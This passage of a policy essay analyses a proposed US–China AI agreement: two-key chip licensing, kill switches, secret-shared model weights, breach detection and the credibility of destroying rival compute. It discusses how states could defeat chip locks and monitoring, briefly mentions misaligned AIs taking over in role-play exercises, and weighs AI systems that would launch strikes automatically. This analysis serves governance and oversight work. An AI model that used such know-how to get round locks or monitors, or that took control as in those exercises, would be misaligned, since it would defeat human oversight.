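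Locking the chips to their owner's key would be the closest equivalent of denaturing, but the history of denaturing is a reason for caution. Baruch thought the public overestimated it, and Wu found that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice. The consultants themselves had warned that future discoveries might defeat it. Negotiators should therefore check whether the distribution of sites would still be tolerable if the locks failed.

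Rough equality may also provide less safety with AI than it would have with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. A state with 50 bombs can deter one with 70. But in an intelligence explosion, if one state began using its four sites a month before its rival, the rival might never catch up.

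### Neutral hosts and single sites

A neutral country seems a natural host for shared machines because it has no frontier AI program that they could strengthen. Plan A's hosts are not very neutral, since Canada is an American ally and Mongolia depends heavily on China. A country far from both rivals would be harder for either to invade quickly, but both could still destroy a site there with long-range missiles or disable it with a kill switch.

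Neutrality offers little protection once a facility matters enough. In early 1940, Norway was neutral and a plant at Vemork was the world's main source of heavy water, which some reactor designs need. French agents took the existing stock away in March. Germany invaded in April and captured the plant. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain did not sabotage it until February 1943, and American bombers attacked it that November. Removing the stock before the invasion was quicker and easier than wrecking the plant afterwards. A shared data center would likewise need a plan for erasing its model weights at short notice.

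Keeping all the shared machines at one site would make them easier to inspect, and staff from both countries could watch the same doors, but whoever seized the site would hold everything, as in the first row of the table. A single jointly owned site is also a poor hostage. Suppose it is worth $10 billion to each side. If China destroys it after an American breach, China loses as much as the United States, so the United States may doubt that China would do it. With separate sites, China loses its own machines only if the United States retaliates.

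The two sides could own separate halls on the same campus, and each could hold a switch that shuts down the other's hall. China could then shut down the American hall and leave its own running, which a missile could not do. But both halls would share a power supply and a host government. A single neutral site suits the small joint data center that Scher and Thiergart proposed for checking records better, because neither side would gain or lose much if somebody seized it.

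### Treaty immunity for the premises

A treaty could make a shared data center legally inviolable, as embassies are. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without permission, and the host must protect it from intruders. If similar rules covered a data center, soldiers who entered without permission would clearly be breaking the treaty, which would give the kind of plain signal that the consultants wanted in 1946.

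The custody rules would not stop soldiers from seizing a facility. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government endorsed the seizure. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to free the hostages and return the building, but Iran ignored the order. It released the last 52 Americans in January 1981, under a deal that returned assets the United States had frozen. Those assets gave Washington leverage that the embassy's legal immunity had not provided.

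A data center also depends on its host far more than an embassy does. The host could cut off the electricity or cooling water and stop the machines without entering the building. Generators with a few days' fuel would give the owner time to save its work and erase its weights, but would not keep the data center running through a long dispute. The treaty would need to count a deliberate power cut as seizure, with an exception for genuine shortages.

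Immunity could also hinder the agreement, because inspectors from the rival state would need a right of entry that embassies do not normally grant. The host would have to consent to the penalty in advance. If China destroyed an American data center in Mongolia without Mongolia's consent, it would be attacking Mongolia as well as punishing the United States. The Mongolian government would want to know when China could act, how much warning people nearby would get and who would pay for the damage. It would probably accept a kill switch much more readily than a missile strike.

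## Splitting control of training and weights between two keys

A kill switch would let a government stop its rival's chips without a missile strike on the host country, but it has to work on machines that the rival owns, guards and can take apart. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes Plan A, in which American chips in Mongolia would need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips in Canada would need them from the United States. Either government could stop the other's chips by ceasing to send these messages.

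In this form of two-key control, a machine runs only while both its owner and the rival state authorize it. Cold War dual-key missiles similarly required authorization from two allies.

### How a chip checks for permission

The method relies on digital signatures. Each government keeps a private key, a long secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail.

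*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how states could govern each other's chips. Its companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that can monitor the AI chip and block it. A sealed enclosure would surround both, and opening it would erase the secrets inside or permanently disable the chip.

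1. While inspectors from both countries watch, the factory installs the American and Chinese public keys in every guarantee processor.
2. The two governments agree on rules, such as a maximum size for training runs, and engineers write them as a program.
3. Each government signs the program with its private key. The guarantee processor installs it only if both signatures are valid.
4. The program carries an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, which the processor compares with its own clock.
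5. Before that date, the governments sign either new rules or an extension of the old ones.
6. If the chip receives neither, it locks or falls back to limited use.

An operating license can also be a separate message. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes it as a small signed file that names one chip, the amount of work it may do and a license number. The chip checks that the name is its own, that the signature is valid and that the number is higher than any it has used, so nobody can use the same license twice. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license specify the oldest version of the rules it accepts. If an owner ignored an update, its chips would lock at the next renewal. They also note that if a license counts work instead of days, an owner might leave chips idle to save up permission for later.

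Restricting an unlicensed chip to limited use is gentler than locking it down. One scheme would cut such a chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. A training run that normally takes a month would then take more than eight years. But 100,000 slowed chips would still do the work of 1,000 at full speed, which is enough to run a finished model on a small scale.

The rival's permission could cover everything a chip does or only certain jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several states' approval for large new training runs, which would not restrict everyday uses. The guarantee processor would have to recognize such a run even if the owner disguised it. Aarne and Petrie consider such a targeted veto harder to build than a license for the whole chip. They also doubt that a program on the chip could always distinguish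 dangerous computations from harmless ones, because the danger often depends on how people use the result.

### What engineers have built so far

As of April 2026, nobody had built a prototype of multiparty control over training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari rated 20 ways of governing chips on a four-point scale and put this one in the lowest category, "speculative." Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who should hold them, or what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond. Off-switches built into the chip, whoever controls them, were rated one step higher, as plausible but without a working prototype.

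Some of the technology needed for two-key control already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip has secret keys fused into it at the factory, runs only firmware with a valid signature, and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. According to Ansari, though, its protected mode could not yet cover a job that used several chips at once, and frontier training uses many thousands.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a kill switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work. It gives customers control over their own agents, which does not help a foreign government. Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), describes a hardware switch. An outside monitor sends a 64-byte coded message that disables or slows the processor, and no software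 on the machine can bypass it. This design has only one key because a single monitor controls the switch.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design that would be much harder to remove. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block checks for authorization independently. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

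Two-key chips are unlikely to be ready for a deal in 2029, the date in Plan A's scenario. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and four more years to deploy them widely. If chip makers began in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones at the frontier. Adding a guarantee processor to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the card that connects them to the network, would be faster but easier to undo.

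A footnote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which supports Plan A, says the cryptographic controls might not be ready in time and that cruder kill switches could be used until they are. One crude method is to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can shut down every chip in a monitored data center from a single point. But an owner who had decided to break the agreement could throw out the inspectors and turn the power back on, whereas a chip that needs a fresh signature would stay off without one.

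### Who has to sign

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. All of them must sign any change to the rules, but a majority can extend the rules already in force.

The main alternative is a vote, in which any *k* of *n* signatures are enough. Blocking a decision then takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. If there are five signatories and a change needs three, two refusals still leave enough signatures to pass it, and only a third refusal blocks it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

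The table compares three rules for renewing a license shared by the United States, China and a bloc of other countries. In each case, changing the rules still requires all three signatures.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | How a party could hold the others to ransom |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Any signatory can threaten to shut everyone down |
| Two of three | 2 | Any two can make demands of the third |
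| Any one | 3 | Any signatory can keep the old rules alive and name a price for accepting stricter ones |

Under a unanimity requirement, every chip would stop if the signatories failed to agree on new rules, and any of them could exploit that. Aarne and Petrie propose extensions to prevent this. The danger is greatest if one state can secretly bypass the locks on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign, wait for everyone else's chips to stop, and keep using its own.

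If a single signature can extend the rules, nobody can force a shutdown, but cheating becomes easier. Suppose all three signatories discover a new danger and agree on a stricter limit. China could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it in some of its data centers, where the chips can't detect that newer rules exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips prove which version they are running and preventing them from reverting to an earlier one. A government could still claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Another possible safeguard is to keep each government's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the government can't approve two conflicting versions, though the details still need research.

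If states vote on the rules themselves, a majority could also use the rules against one state. A coalition might pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. Updates can also change who must approve the next one, so a coalition that won one vote might be able to remove a rival's key. Major states would probably insist on a veto for these reasons.

With only two signatories, requiring a majority to extend the license is the same as requiring unanimity, so either government can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, neither government can stop any chips alone, so neither holds a hostage. Adding a third signatory with a two-of-three rule would let the United States and a friendly bloc keep American chips running whatever China did, but the chips work as hostages only if each rival can stop the other's machines alone.

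A shared license and Plan A's exchange of "continue" messages both let one state stop the other's chips by refusing approval, but the consequences for the refusing state differ. If every chip depends on the same license, China can stop the American chips only by stopping its own. If each side licenses only the other's chips, China's keep running until the United States retaliates. China would then lose less by carrying out its threat, which makes the threat more believable after a real breach but also more tempting to use as blackmail.

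Controlling chips with keys has an advantage over threatening data centers with missiles once a third power catches up. Forethought asks where Europe's data centers should go if Europe is that power. If some were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to deal with the rest. A chip's location matters less if it needs a license from both countries, but each additional license creates another opportunity for blackmail.

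### The case for accepting a veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the veto in place. Advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps catastrophically, so they think it could be reasonable to require every major power's consent before anyone develops it further. A veto would also give a state that was falling behind some leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology, even if it seldom used the veto. They describe this as a less explosive version of the threats in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

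The argument is strongest if a veto stops research without stopping hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie would separate chips used to develop AI from chips used to run finished models. When a license expired, the chips running finished models would fall back to permanent baseline rules that allowed ordinary use and prevented research. Refusing to renew the license would then stop new models for a while, but the world could keep using the ones it already relied on.

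Baseline rules would be hard to build into early hardware. They are also hard to revise, so a security flaw in them might be permanent. And research is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and a chip used to answer customers' questions can also run an AI researcher.

Even with a reliable baseline, a veto would affect the two rivals differently. A long freeze on research would stop the leader from extending its lead, while the follower would give up a race it expected to lose. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find an indefinite ban on their own frontier research unacceptable. The American government would probably want to limit how long China could keep refusing, but after that limit the Chinese veto would no longer work as a penalty.

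Locks also carry a risk that inspections don't: if one side secretly defeats the locks on its own machines, the other side will still have locked chips when it finds out. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable, because the injured side could respond at once. Locks do make it harder to leave an agreement suddenly, which matters most if a few hours or days outside the rules could be decisive.

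### How long a license should last

Suppose the United States receives a 90-day license on Monday and China discovers a serious breach on Tuesday. China can refuse to renew, but the American chips will run for another 89 days, which may be long enough to finish a large training run. If the chips' renewal dates are spread evenly over the 90 days, half of the chips will still be working after six weeks. An owner who can store two 90-day licenses in advance would have 180 days, and the 2024 firmware design recommends storing several to avoid interruptions.

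A one-day license would stop the machines within a day, whether a state withheld its signature or a damaged cable, a cyberattack or an official's mistake delayed it. Data centers that cost $500 billion and last five years lose about $270 million in value each day they sit idle, not counting losses to everyone who depends on them.

The conflict is unavoidable because a chip receives nothing whether the rival has refused to sign or the connection has failed. Renewing early helps, but only up to a point. If a license lasts *L* days and the owner renews it every *R* days, the chips can always keep running through an outage of *L* − *R* days, but they also keep running for between *L* − *R* and *L* days after a refusal.

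| License lasts | Owner renews it | Chips stop after a refusal in | Outage they can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 60 to 90 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | Every day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days |
| 1 day | Every hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |

Chips that can survive a week without contact will also run for at least a week after a refusal. A signed order to stop would not solve this, because the owner controls the building and could block the order.

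Better communications allow licenses that expire sooner. Petrie and Aarne note that a license can travel by any route, so the chips need no internet connection. A government could send each license by both cable and satellite, and keep a courier ready in case both failed. One-way data links could bring licenses in without letting secrets out.

How short a license needs to be depends on how quickly a cheater could win. Forethought calculates that under Plan A, the growth in compute would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. One that would otherwise take a year would take about 15 days in 2033 and 15 hours in 2040. On those figures, a 90-day license would be almost useless in 2033, and a one-day license would be too long by 2040. The speeds are very uncertain, but licenses would have to get shorter as compute grew.

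Aarne and Petrie would let each update set its own lifetime. They expect the earliest versions to last about a month, so that engineers can replace faulty ones quickly, and later versions to last longer. That schedule suits software maintenance, but for deterrence, lifetimes should shrink over time. Negotiators would need to agree on this at the beginning, because if each reduction required both signatures, a government planning to cheat could refuse to sign.

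Research chips could also have licenses that renew daily, since losing a day of research is usually tolerable, while chips that serve customers could keep 90-day licenses. An outage would then do considerably less harm, provided inspectors could stop a government from moving its research to the chips with longer licenses.

### Processors built by both sides

Each government also has to trust that the guarantee processor has no hidden functions, just as it has to trust the chips in a joint data center. Publishing the design would help, but a suspicious government might still want its own processor.

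Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each machine, one built by each bloc to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the machine would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in the American processor would then be useless to the United States, because the Chinese one would not share it. Countries outside both blocs could trust the machine too, as long as they didn't think the blocs were colluding. If security added 5 percent to the cost of a machine with one processor, it might add 10 percent with two.

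The enclosure needs similar treatment, since anyone who got inside might tamper with the part that compares the two outputs. The blocs could nest one enclosure inside another, or each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give the builder a good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not let each side build the other's guarantee processors, because the builder could include a deliberate flaw that lets it restrict its rival's chips.

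Requiring agreement creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. Either processor can lock the machine by giving a wrong answer, so each bloc gains an unofficial kill switch that looks like a malfunction. This is less alarming when the rival already has an official one, though a government could use the unofficial switch without admitting it. Accidental failures would also be more common. If one processor in 1,000 fails in a year, a data center with 100,000 machines loses about 100 if each machine has one processor and about 200 if each has two that must agree.

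Petrie and Aarne mention adding a third processor from another manufacturer and letting the majority decide. A machine would then stop only if two of its processors failed, which would happen less than once a year in the same data center. But two manufacturers could conspire against the third, as two signatories can in a vote.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a different design, with no shared processors or other chips that both sides have to trust. It keeps the fast hardware apart from a few very simple security devices and collects evidence mainly by tapping network cables. Like the jointly trusted data center for re-running samples, it is meant to check what the machines have done, so a state that also wanted to be able to stop them would still need a lock.

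### Locking up the weights

Joint custody of weights starts with encrypting them and dividing the decryption key between the two governments, because operating licenses don't protect a model once somebody has copied it to other machines.

Adi Shamir showed how to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the secret is the number 6. A straight line starts at a height of 6 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, with each step to the right, so its height is 9 after one step and 12 after two. The United States gets the first of these points and China gets the second. Together they can draw the line and trace it back to 6. Neither can do so alone, because a single point is compatible with any starting height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures one point reveals nothing about the secret.

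A third country could receive another point on the same line, and then any two of the three could recover the key. This would protect the model if one government lost its share, but it would also let either rival open the weights with the third country's help. To require all three, the designers would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

Dividing the key would also make weights a better hostage. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, China can make all of them unusable, including the owner's backups, by withholding its share. This works only if no unencrypted copy has ever left the protected machines, so the model would have to be trained inside them from the start. Existing models could not qualify because their developers already have unencrypted copies.

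Secret sharing protects the weights only until someone runs the model. Methods for computing on divided data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model, so the chips need the actual weights. The two governments would therefore send their shares to a guarantee processor, which would join them and decrypt the weights inside the sealed enclosure. From then on, the model would be only as safe as the hardware. China could not reverse this by withholding its share later, so the weights would also need an operating license, and the enclosure would erase its decrypted copy when the license expired.

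A large model also has to run across many chips, so its data would travel between enclosures. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting everything that leaves an enclosure so that only specific approved devices can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100 chips would take about 3 percent of the chips' computing power, which is low enough to be practical.

Hardware secure enough to control training may still be too weak to protect weights. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would have to compromise many chips to train a forbidden model, but perhaps only one to steal a finished model. They propose testing a random one in 1,000 devices, which would catch at least one tampered device about 63 percent of the time if a state had tampered with 1,000, but only 0.1 percent of the time if it had tampered with one. Petrie and Aarne believe that a determined government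 could probably defeat today's best enclosures, though nobody outside the field's secret programs knows at what cost.

Negotiators should rely on divided keys mainly for models in storage. For models in use, Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement that requires less of the rival. The leading state could give the other irrevocable permission to run the leading state's model on protected chips. The other state could use the model in private but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would give China a benefit from the agreement instead of a hold over the United States. The United States would still depend on the chips' enclosure to protect its model in a building full of Chinese engineers.

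### Settling a dispute before the license runs out

Keys determine whose consent a chip needs, but governments still need a way to agree. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers almost no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual destruction, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." In the plan's scenario, countries ban training methods that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. A guarantee processor can count signatures but has no way to measure that clout.

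Kokotajlo replied that open research and MACD would be an improvement even if governments had to improvise. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself keep governments from signing. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite danger, a rival able to cripple the economy, to avoid a vague one. Nuclear deterrence at least has a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles, but deciding whether an AI project has become dangerous may depend on a panel of experts who disagree.

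Research on enforcement mostly doesn't address this question. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's rules, the institution that settles disputes and punishes violations, and the technical means of enforcement. They compare only the technical means in eight proposed agreements. Four include kill switches, four require an authority to approve training in advance, and three include licensing that works without an internet connection. A government could adopt all three measures and still not know how to respond when its rival called a new technique dangerous.

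The licensing system does force negotiators to settle in advance what happens if they fail to agree, so both governments at least know which side that default favors. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban models that keep learning while they work, and Chinese regulators don't. If the chips stop unless both governments renew the rules, the United States can hold out for a ban, at the risk of a general shutdown. If the old rules continue automatically, China can keep using the technique and has little reason to bargain.

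Defaults could vary by subject. Licenses for existing uses might renew automatically unless inspectors had found hidden chips or lost access to a site. A new technique that either side challenged might be off limits for 60 days while experts from both countries examined it. The critic doubts that the two governments would ever accept the same tiebreaker. A temporary pause would not break the tie, but it would be a smaller concession than a binding vote because each government could still refuse at the end. They would also find it easier to agree on these defaults at the start, before either knew which of its own companies would have its work challenged first.

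## Detecting a breach and carrying out the penalty

Agreed defaults can keep a dispute over a new technique from stopping every chip, but if one state is already cheating, its rival has to act before the cheater benefits from the breach. The rival must notice that something is wrong, confirm it, choose a response and stop the machines. The times below are rough estimates. The fast case assumes live records and one-day licenses, and the slow case assumes monthly audits, a cautious government and seven-day licenses.

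| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice suspicious activity | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Confirm a breach | 1 day | 14 days |
| Decide on the penalty | 1 day | 14 days |
| Disable or destroy the machines | 1 day | 7 days |
| Total | About 3 days | 65 days |

The Cuban Missile Crisis gives some idea of how long a government takes to confirm a threat and decide on a response when it is trying hard. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on October 14, 1962. President Kennedy learned of them two days later and announced a naval blockade six days after that, on October 22. The process took eight days even though the photographs were unusually clear evidence.

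### How fast a cheat could win

Forethought estimates that an intelligence explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 15 hours in 2040. The estimate uses Plan A's projections, in which the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Growth then slows, and compute increases roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which gives speed-ups of about 25 times by 2033 and 600 times by 2040.

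A government that acted within three days would have 12 days to spare in 2033 but would be more than two days late in 2040. In the slow case, it would be too late in both years.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay doubts that a year of progress could ever shrink to a day. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, extra chips won't speed it up. If one week of the original year can't be shortened for this reason, the explosion would take about three weeks in 2033 and seven and a half days in 2040, and the fast response would be quick enough both times. Whether MACD could work in 2040 may therefore depend on how many slow steps AI research still has by then, which nobody knows.

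### What inspectors can see

Satellites can show where a data center is and how quickly it is growing, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one independent check among several, because permits and company announcements are not enough on their own.

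Taps on the network cables can reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster of chips. The taps, rather than the operator, would make the digital fingerprints that auditors later check the records against.

The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would link each pass of data through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. Inspectors could then distinguish training from ordinary use and check that only approved models were running. But this evidence is more useful for confirming a breach than for detecting one, because an inspector has to ask about the right moment or find it in a random sample.

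Engineers also have to finish developing the network taps. Splitting the light in a fiber-optic cable weakens the signal on each branch, so the taps may need amplifiers. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists this among several unsolved problems. Manufacturers would also have to make taps that can handle the enormous traffic between AI chips. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on machines that only run trained models.

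Operators may try to mislead the auditors. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job and disclose how much of their compute goes into making AI more capable. They think their basic audit would fail under serious pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be enough for slowing down a company, but if a state could hide 6 percent of its compute after 100-fold growth, it would be hiding six times as much as it had in total at signing.

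Kokotajlo wants research data centers to publish live public logs of their activity. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July, he argued that companies could misbehave between auditors' visits, and that a few auditors might not recognize dangerous work disguised as safety research. Rival companies and foreign governments reading the logs would have the expertise and the motive to raise the alarm. However, his plan keeps data centers that serve customers private, which makes them an obvious place to hide research.

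The logs may also become less informative. Most models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers might later switch to more efficient designs that don't. Inspectors could still prove that a calculation took place by re-running it. But if AI systems are doing the research, inspectors also need to know what those systems were trying to achieve, which would be harder to tell.

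### Why a faster switch would not be enough

A company can stop its own AI jobs quickly because it controls the machines and employs the people who give the order to stop. It doesn't have to prove to a rival that the order is justified, and it can restart the jobs after a false alarm.

Governments would gain much less from a switch that worked almost instantly. It would shorten the fast case from about three days to two, and the slow case from 65 days to 58. Most of the delay comes from noticing and confirming a breach and deciding how to respond.

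### What a cheat could do in the meantime

Forethought describes a state that undermines the monitoring, starts a secret intelligence explosion and keeps copying its new weights and research to a safe place. It also prepares to defend its own data centers for as long as possible and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival finds out. Even if the state loses every exposed machine, the saved copies give it a head start in the next race.

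By then, a cheat might have millions of expert-level AIs searching for flaws in the monitoring. Forethought suggests making AI systems worldwide refuse such work, but concedes that people who strengthen the monitoring also have to study its flaws. Under the agreement, published methods that governments had banned as dangerous would also accumulate, and a cheat could adopt all of them almost at once.

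Destroying the machines could take too long as well. The cheat might secretly disable the chips' shutdown mechanism in advance, then disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to protect the data centers. One possible remedy, suggested by Forethought, is to ban American forces from the region around American data centers, with similar rules for other countries. But keeping American forces away from Mongolia would make it easier for China to seize the data centers there as well as to destroy them.

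Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck their own chips if a rival's troops are about to take over. That is plausible if the owner's only aim is to keep the rival from getting the chips. But a government halfway through an intelligence explosion might order its staff to keep the machines running as long as possible.

### Why the injured side might not punish

Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's compute would choose not to. Under MACD, destroying data centers is supposed to be the punishment for something else, such as a secret training run. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American machines, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones, and fear of this would discourage China from punishing the breach. Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide here because fear of Russian retaliation deters the United States from attacking in the first place.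 China would also have much more left to protect than a country that had just suffered a nuclear attack.

The penalty could also leave China further behind. Under Plan A, each country keeps some compute in reserve, beyond the reach of MACD, and the reserves match what each country had before the deal.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
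| Share of the reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Before the penalty, China has a little more than half as much compute as the United States. If each destroys the other's exposed machines, only the reserves are left, and China has a tenth as much. Punishing a Chinese breach would therefore improve the United States' relative position, which makes the American threat more believable than the Chinese one.

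Other countries' machines matter even more. If compute grew 10,000-fold by 2040 and the United States and China then destroyed only each other's data centers, the rest of the world would have about 5,000 times as much compute as their two reserves combined. Neither country could sensibly carry out the penalty unless it also covered those machines.

The penalty would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centers, because a cheat that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild, and one that kept its robots could build new factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival can easily destroy. Forethought concludes that carrying out MACD would mean destroying most of the physical economy. It notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects vastly greater pressure against a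 penalty on this scale.

Adapting Aarne and Petrie's model of the incentive to cheat can show how frightened China would have to be. Suppose the United States has cheated and pulled ahead, and China values winning at 2, losing at 0.4 and a disaster at 0.

- If China does nothing, it has a 25 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.8 multiplied by the chance that the fast explosion doesn't end in disaster.
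- If China punishes the breach, its chance of winning drops to 10 percent, and it loses data centers worth 0.2. The slower race that follows has a 10 percent risk of disaster. Its expected payoff is about 0.30.

On these numbers, China should punish only if it thinks the fast explosion has more than a 62 percent chance of ending in disaster. Even if losing its own data centers did China no harm, the threshold would still be 37 percent. This is why, as Forethought concludes, MACD depends on both governments remaining firmly convinced that such an explosion is unacceptably dangerous. A new president might not be convinced, and a few days of hesitation could let the cheater win.

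### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and considers that an advantage. He doesn't want governments destroying each other's compute over tariffs or a trade deal. He wants the penalty to be so costly that a government would use it only to prevent something it feared more. For lesser breaches, he would rely on ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs or leaving a country out of the next Olympics.

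Kokotajlo also admits that a state could call its rivals' bluff. He imagines a new U.S. president who favors AI, and companies with a plausible argument that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. He still prefers this to the present race because the world would have had several more years to prepare. He adds that if the other governments expected the United States to use superintelligence to conquer the world, they would destroy the machines.

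That reply is convincing for a breach that looks like an attempt at conquest, but less so for one that looks moderately dangerous. A government could exploit this by moving in small steps, each too minor to justify the penalty. The decision would also depend on the same disputed expert judgment that Kokotajlo calls his greatest concern, because regulators might approve something very dangerous.

His team's role-playing exercises give some support to the worry about new presidents. About ten of them began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than exercises that began with a race. But in roughly two cases, players limited compute without making research transparent, a new administration later removed the limits, and misaligned AIs then took over. A few games are weak evidence of how governments would behave,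 and more transparency might have changed the result.

Agreeing on triggers in advance might shorten the argument over whether to punish. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, Buterin suggests that people who disagree about the danger of AI should name events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honor such an agreement, because they have already ignored many supposed red lines. Triggers in a treaty would work better if inspectors could measure them, which makes an owner cutting the network taps a much clearer trigger than research becoming dangerous.

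### Automatic execution and false alarms

Forethought suggests that governments could overcome their reluctance to carry out the penalty by giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems. These systems would bomb data centers when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. A state that cheated could then no longer hope that its rival would decide not to strike.

Even a reliable system's risk of a false alarm adds up over years of operation. If it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, its chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9999<sup>3,650</sup>, or about 31 percent. The table compares other arrangements.

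| Who can trigger the penalty | Chance of a false alarm each day | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 10,000 | 31% |
| Either of two systems, one in each country | About 2 in 10,000 | 52% |
| Two systems that must agree and fail independently | 1 in 100 million | 0.004% |
| Two systems that must agree, when 1 percent of false alarms affect both | About 1 in 1 million | 0.4% |

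Requiring two detection systems to agree greatly reduces false alarms, even if a software update or a cyberattack occasionally sets off both. But it also makes real breaches easier to miss. If each system independently catches 90 percent of breaches, both will catch only 81 percent of them.

If a breach occurs once every 20 years on average and a single system detects 90 percent of them, only about 55 percent of its alarms will be real. If breaches occur once a century, the figure falls to 20 percent. A government would therefore have good reason to check an alarm before destroying anything, but it might not have time if an intelligence explosion took 15 hours.

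Automatic bombing would also conflict with the understanding Bessent described in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. And it would entrust weapons to an AI system under an agreement that exists because governments don't yet trust such systems. Someone who hacked the system or fed it false evidence could trigger the bombing.

An expiring license is a gentler form of automation. A divided government can punish its rival by failing to renew the license, without having to agree on an attack. The license system could also withhold renewal automatically after an alarm while people investigated. If $500 billion of machines lost $270 million in value for each idle day, a mistaken week-long stop would cost about $1.9 billion. With the single system in the table, false alarms over ten years would cost about $0.7 billion on average if each stopped the machines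 for a week, compared with about $150 billion if the first one destroyed them. That is a strong reason to automate suspension and leave destruction to people.

### Smaller penalties and smaller reserves

Threats of limited penalties, such as suspending a rival's research chips for a week or destroying one data center, are more believable than threats to destroy everything because a government would find them easier to carry out. They are also easier to use for blackmail, which is why Kokotajlo wants the penalty to hurt the government that imposes it. An agreement could limit the risk of blackmail by allowing suspensions only for listed breaches and requiring new evidence to extend them.

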